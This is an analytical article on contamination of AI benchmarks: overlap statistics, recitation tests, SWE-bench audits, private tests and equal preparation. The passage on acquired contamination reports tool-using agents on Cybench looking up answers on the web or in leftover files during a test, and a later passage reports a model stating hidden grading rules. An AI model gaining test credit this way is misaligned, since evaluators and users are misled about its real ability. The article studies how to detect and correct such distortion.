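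An overlap statistic of 5% could describe either situation. Developers' estimates of how much overlap raises scores also vary widely. GPT-4's HumanEval score fell by 1.4 points when OpenAI removed the matching problems, while Meta estimated that overlap might have added up to 14 points to Llama 3's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. To judge a score, a reader would want to know how many copies of the test questions were in the training data, at what stage of training they appeared, and how the model scored on the questions without a match.

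### Five types of contamination

Some contamination leaves no copy of the test in the training data. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination by what reaches the model, ordered so that the usual remedy for one type does not remove the next. The last column of the table applies these types to overlap statistics.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Usual remedy | Would a search of the training data show it? |
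|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any wording or language | A copy of the test on a public site | Keep the questions private | Often, if the wording is close |
| Derivative | The material behind the question | Published case reports used to write a private genetics test | Control the sources, or combine several in one question | Only where the test quotes its source |
| Temporal | The outcome the question asks about | A gene discovery that the model is supposed to predict from older evidence | Ask about matters still open when training ended | No |
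| Distributional | The pattern that a family of questions follows | New word problems built on a familiar template | Change names and numbers, then compare scores | Rarely |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A bug fix left in the history of the code that the model has to repair | Isolate the test and review the record of each run | No |

Paraphrases and translations count as direct contamination, because keeping the test private would have prevented them. The accusation about o3 and ARC-AGI concerned the distributional type. Angulo and colleagues set no general limit on familiarity, since the right limit depends on the ability the test is supposed to measure. They ask evaluators to decide in advance which changes to a question should make no difference, such as new names or numbers, and to report the score with and without those changes. A drop larger than chance would explain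 would be evidence, though not proof, that the model relies on the template.

A training-data statistic cannot detect acquired contamination, which occurs when a model finds answers during the test. A model that can use tools may find an answer on the web or in a leftover file, as agents did on Cybench, and this may happen in one run but not the next. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record it for each run, since a benchmark's designer cannot rule it out in advance. A developer could correctly report zero overlap and still publish a score that came partly from answers the model looked up. This matters more as developers test more of their models as agents.

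### The reply

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that n-grams are coarse, that a single number can't capture the different kinds of overlap, and that searches miss paraphrases, summaries and translations. But they argue that inferring overlap from a model's behaviour, without the data, has far greater limitations, and that methods will improve once more developers report.

Better methods exist for anyone who has the training data. Yang and colleagues, for example, found the training passages closest in meaning to each test question, then used a strong language model to check whether any of them was the same question reworded. The proposal would let developers report the results of such a search instead of an n-gram count.

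The reply is less convincing as a defence of publishing only a percentage. A low figure from a weak search may reassure readers more than no figure would, and most published figures came from searches with the weaknesses described here. Zhang and colleagues' survey did require a clear description of the method, which helps readers who know what a search for 13-grams can miss. Examples of the matching text would help other readers, and for a public test they would reveal little about the training data.

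## Other answers: detection from outside, hidden or new tests, and equal preparation

Publishing an overlap statistic requires the developer's cooperation, and few developers have cooperated. Outsiders don't need that cooperation if they can tell from a model's answers that it was trained on a test, or if they use a test that can't have been in its training data. Some researchers doubt that leaked questions are the main distortion of test scores, because developers legitimately train models for the kinds of tasks that appear in tests.

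### Looking for overlap from outside

Zhang and colleagues discuss three early methods. In one, Golchin and Surdeanu give a model the name of a dataset, the relevant part (such as "test") and the beginning of an item, then check whether the model continues with the original wording or something close. In another, Shi and colleagues look at the words in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few very unlikely words, so a text without any is probably familiar to the model.

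Oren and colleagues detect overlap using the order of a test's questions. A model that has never seen the test should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. If it has not seen the test, the published order would get a higher probability than all of 99 random orders only once in 100 times by chance. Such a result is therefore good evidence that the training data included the test file.

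A big advantage of these methods is that outsiders choose which tests to check, without the developer having a say. They also measure what a model has retained, which may matter more to a reader than what was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues object that a developer could tune a model not to reveal its training data. Even with an honest developer, the methods work only under certain conditions, such as when the training data contains enough copies of the test to leave a trace.

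Researchers can also easily read too much into weak signals. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 513 MMLU questions. They hid either a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked the model to restore it. They flagged a question if the model restored the exact word or at least half of the option. This happened for 72.5% of questions on average, and they concluded that the models had memorised most of the questions. But a fluent model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so they needed a comparison with questions the models could not have seen. They compared the results with picking words at random instead. The models exactly restored a hidden wrong option 14.2% of the time, which is more suggestive of memorisation, though some wrong options are also easy to guess.

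### Models that recite the test

Much better evidence came in November 2026 from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR. They tested four public base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training, on 20 benchmarks. An evaluator usually shows a base model several solved examples and a test question, then stops it after its answer. The team let the models keep writing. Base models tend to continue the pattern with more questions and answers, which the team compared with the rest of the test set.

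A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options or passage, and the correct answer, none of which was in the prompt. The model's text could differ from the original only in capitalization and spacing. For HumanEval, the model also had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | GSM8K recited | OpenBookQA recited | Average score | Average with no credit for recited items |
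|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

It is very hard to explain these results without exposure to the tests. ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced the typo "examble" from a HumanEval problem. After answering a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, ERNIE then wrote the next questions in their published order, and 14 of the next 15 matched completely. The exception is WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. All four models produced between 12% and 15% of it, probably because a model given one sentence can easily write the other.

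If a model can recite a test, its developer could probably have found that test in the training data, since even a basic n-gram search should catch word-for-word copies. The developer may still have included it by accident, because a web crawler could have collected it.

A model's failure to recite test items proves much less. No model recited a complete item from HellaSwag or the 500-question mathematics test MATH-500, but the team states that this does not show that the training data was clean. A model may have learned an answer without being able to write out the question unprompted, and a model that saw only a reworded copy has no exact text to recite. The method also needs a base model that outsiders can run freely, which rules out most leading commercial models.

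The team's adjusted score, Anti-Hack, gives no credit for recited items, and it moved ERNIE from first to last among the four. This score is too harsh as an estimate of ability. ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so its score fell from 100% to 3.66%, even though it solved all of the other six. The published figures also imply that it correctly answered about 86% of the unrecited GSM8K questions, compared with 91% of the whole test, and about 97% of the unrecited OpenBookQA questions, compared with 99% overall.

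If ERNIE had not seen the questions it did not recite, memorisation may have added only a few points. But a training set that contained 80% of GSM8K probably contained the rest, so these scores don't show that memorisation had little effect. The adjustment can also be too lenient. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but only 6.1% of it counted as leaked for ERNIE, presumably because its reference solutions differ. The adjustment therefore still gave ERNIE credit for problems it had clearly seen.

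The team also repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on whether AI agents know grading rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. This is weaker evidence than recitation, because an automatic judge identified the rules and a model can guess some of them. For example, Kimi listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests required for a Bach-style chorale, but ranges for four-part singing are fairly standard.

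*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ends with a call for routine decontamination reports from developers, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues want. The paper evidently does not present outside detection as a substitute for reporting.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

A developer can also use outside methods on its competitors. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) why it had stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each problem, the model has to fix a reported bug without seeing the tests that check the fix.

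One reason was that many of those tests were bad. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. The two faults can combine, because prior exposure to a problem helps most when its tests require something that nobody could infer from the description.

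OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had the problem's description, the original human fix and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific detail the questioned model revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

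All three models reproduced details of some problems. GPT-5.2 gave the exact lines of a fix after a short hint, and Gemini produced the description and fix for a problem from its ID alone. Claude quoted a comment and some code from the Astropy project word for word. The fix removed that code from Astropy, so Claude could have learned it from the project's public history without seeing SWE-bench.

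This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published examples rather than rates, so we can't tell which model had the bigger advantage. OpenAI could also have searched its own training data for the 500 fixes and published the result, as it did with other tests for GPT-4, but the post contains no such figure.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) responds to the same episode with the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test. This would spread the work beyond developers, but leaderboard operators usually cannot see the training data and would have to rely on outside detection.

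### Private, renewed and marked tests

A simpler answer is to use tests that developers can't train on. If the questions never become public, crawlers can't collect them, and nobody can post reworded versions that an n-gram search would miss.

Zhang and colleagues reply that private tests move the problem of trust from the developer to the test's owner. Unless the owner shares the questions with a trustworthy third party, everyone else must take one organisation's word that the questions are valid. The faults in SWE-bench Verified make this a serious objection, because OpenAI found them by reading the problems and their tests. A developer could also still keep the questions when someone runs the test through its interface.

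Designers can also write questions about material that appeared after a model's training ended. This works for that model, but later models may train on the questions, so designers have to keep adding new ones, as LiveBench does at regular intervals. Zhang and colleagues point out that this costs money, may not be feasible in every field, and makes progress over time harder to interpret. If the best score rises from 50% to 60% after an update, the models may have improved or the new questions may be easier.

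Canary strings, the unique markers that BIG-bench introduced, take much less work. A model that can produce a test's string was probably trained on the test, or at least on a page that mentions the string. The method depends on developers to filter out marked pages and on everyone who copies the test to keep the string. If a designer took material from older sources, those sources won't contain the string. Parts of BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training data despite its canary string.

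A replacement test can have problems of its own. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI withdrew the advice because of the quality of the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

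### Whether private tests last longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that private ones were about as saturated as public ones. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. The team measured this by comparing the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

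S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

The team calculated SE as if each test had the square root of its actual number of questions, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. Suppose the top score on a 10,000-question test is 90% and the fifth is 86%. If the test is counted as having 100 questions, SE is about 4.6 points, R is 0.87 and S is 0.47, which the team would call moderate saturation. If all 10,000 questions are counted, SE is about 0.46 points and S is practically zero. When the team used the actual number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The claim that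 nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on using the square root.

The finding about private tests is weaker still, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. With so few, the team could easily have missed a real difference, so its statement that the data reject the hypothesis is too strong. The result does show that keeping a test private doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful for ranking models.

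It shows almost nothing about contamination. Five models may score nearly the same because they all memorised the questions or because they all learned the subject. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated if one model has seen the questions and pulls ahead of the others. ERNIE's five-point lead before the adjustment may be an example.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) attributes much of the saturation in agent benchmarks to pass/fail grading. When Hu reran Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on quantities that the grading did not measure.

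### The same preparation for every model

A test may compare models unfairly even if none of its questions appeared in their training data. A developer can raise a model's MMLU score by training it on thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

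They collected 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. They modelled accuracy, A, as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models after allowing for computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

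The team then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises to prepare for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, whose advantage fell to half a point on each test.

This could mean that the newer models had only had more practice, or that the extra training hid a real difference in ability. Two more experiments support the first explanation. When the team gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models gained an advantage of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to that of the newer models. This advantage disappeared once all of the models had the same training.

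The other experiment changed the question format. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage when tested this way. When the team instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, their lead nearly vanished when the team stopped asking for a letter. Memorised questions would not explain why the lead depended on the format.

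This is strong evidence that practice distorted comparisons among models of that period. An overlap statistic would not reveal this distortion, because the practice questions share no text with the test. But the remedy requires permission to train the model further, which outsiders often don't have, and enough suitable exercises, which would be difficult to assemble for long agent tasks. It also measures what a model can do after additional training, while most users get the model as released. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people usually adapt base models before using them, and they found similar results with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

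Equal preparation is also unlikely to offset the advantage of leaked answers. If one model has memorised the solutions to HumanEval, training its competitors on more programming exercises won't give them the same solutions.

Hardt has since written a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reported in October that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The publisher's description of the book explains the phrase by recounting that statisticians advised locking test sets away, but practitioners put them online and the field advanced anyway. This history is a reason not to assume that public tests are worthless, but it is less reassuring about today's models because much of that success came when designers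 supplied a separate training set, as they did for the image benchmark ImageNet.

### Clearing a model and ranking models

Proponents of these approaches disagree partly over whether outside evidence can show that a model has not seen a test. Recitation can show that a model has seen a test, but a model may also have seen a test without reciting it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want evidence from the training data, although a weak search of the data can also miss copies. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent training for the test task, so they adjust for it instead. The one good defence for a developer that won't release its data is to show that its model does equally well on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. This would show that the old score was not misleading, though it would not prove that the model had never seen the old test.

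Overlap statistics and equal preparation also serve different purposes. A company that wants to know whether a model can fix its software needs to know if the published score is accurate, and an overlap statistic helps with that. Equal preparation can't be used to check the score, because it changes the model. It is better suited to ranking models, where inflated scores do little harm if the inflation is the same for every model. The four base models recited from 7% to 96% of the HumanEval problems, so a fair ranking would need information about overlap as well as equal preparation.
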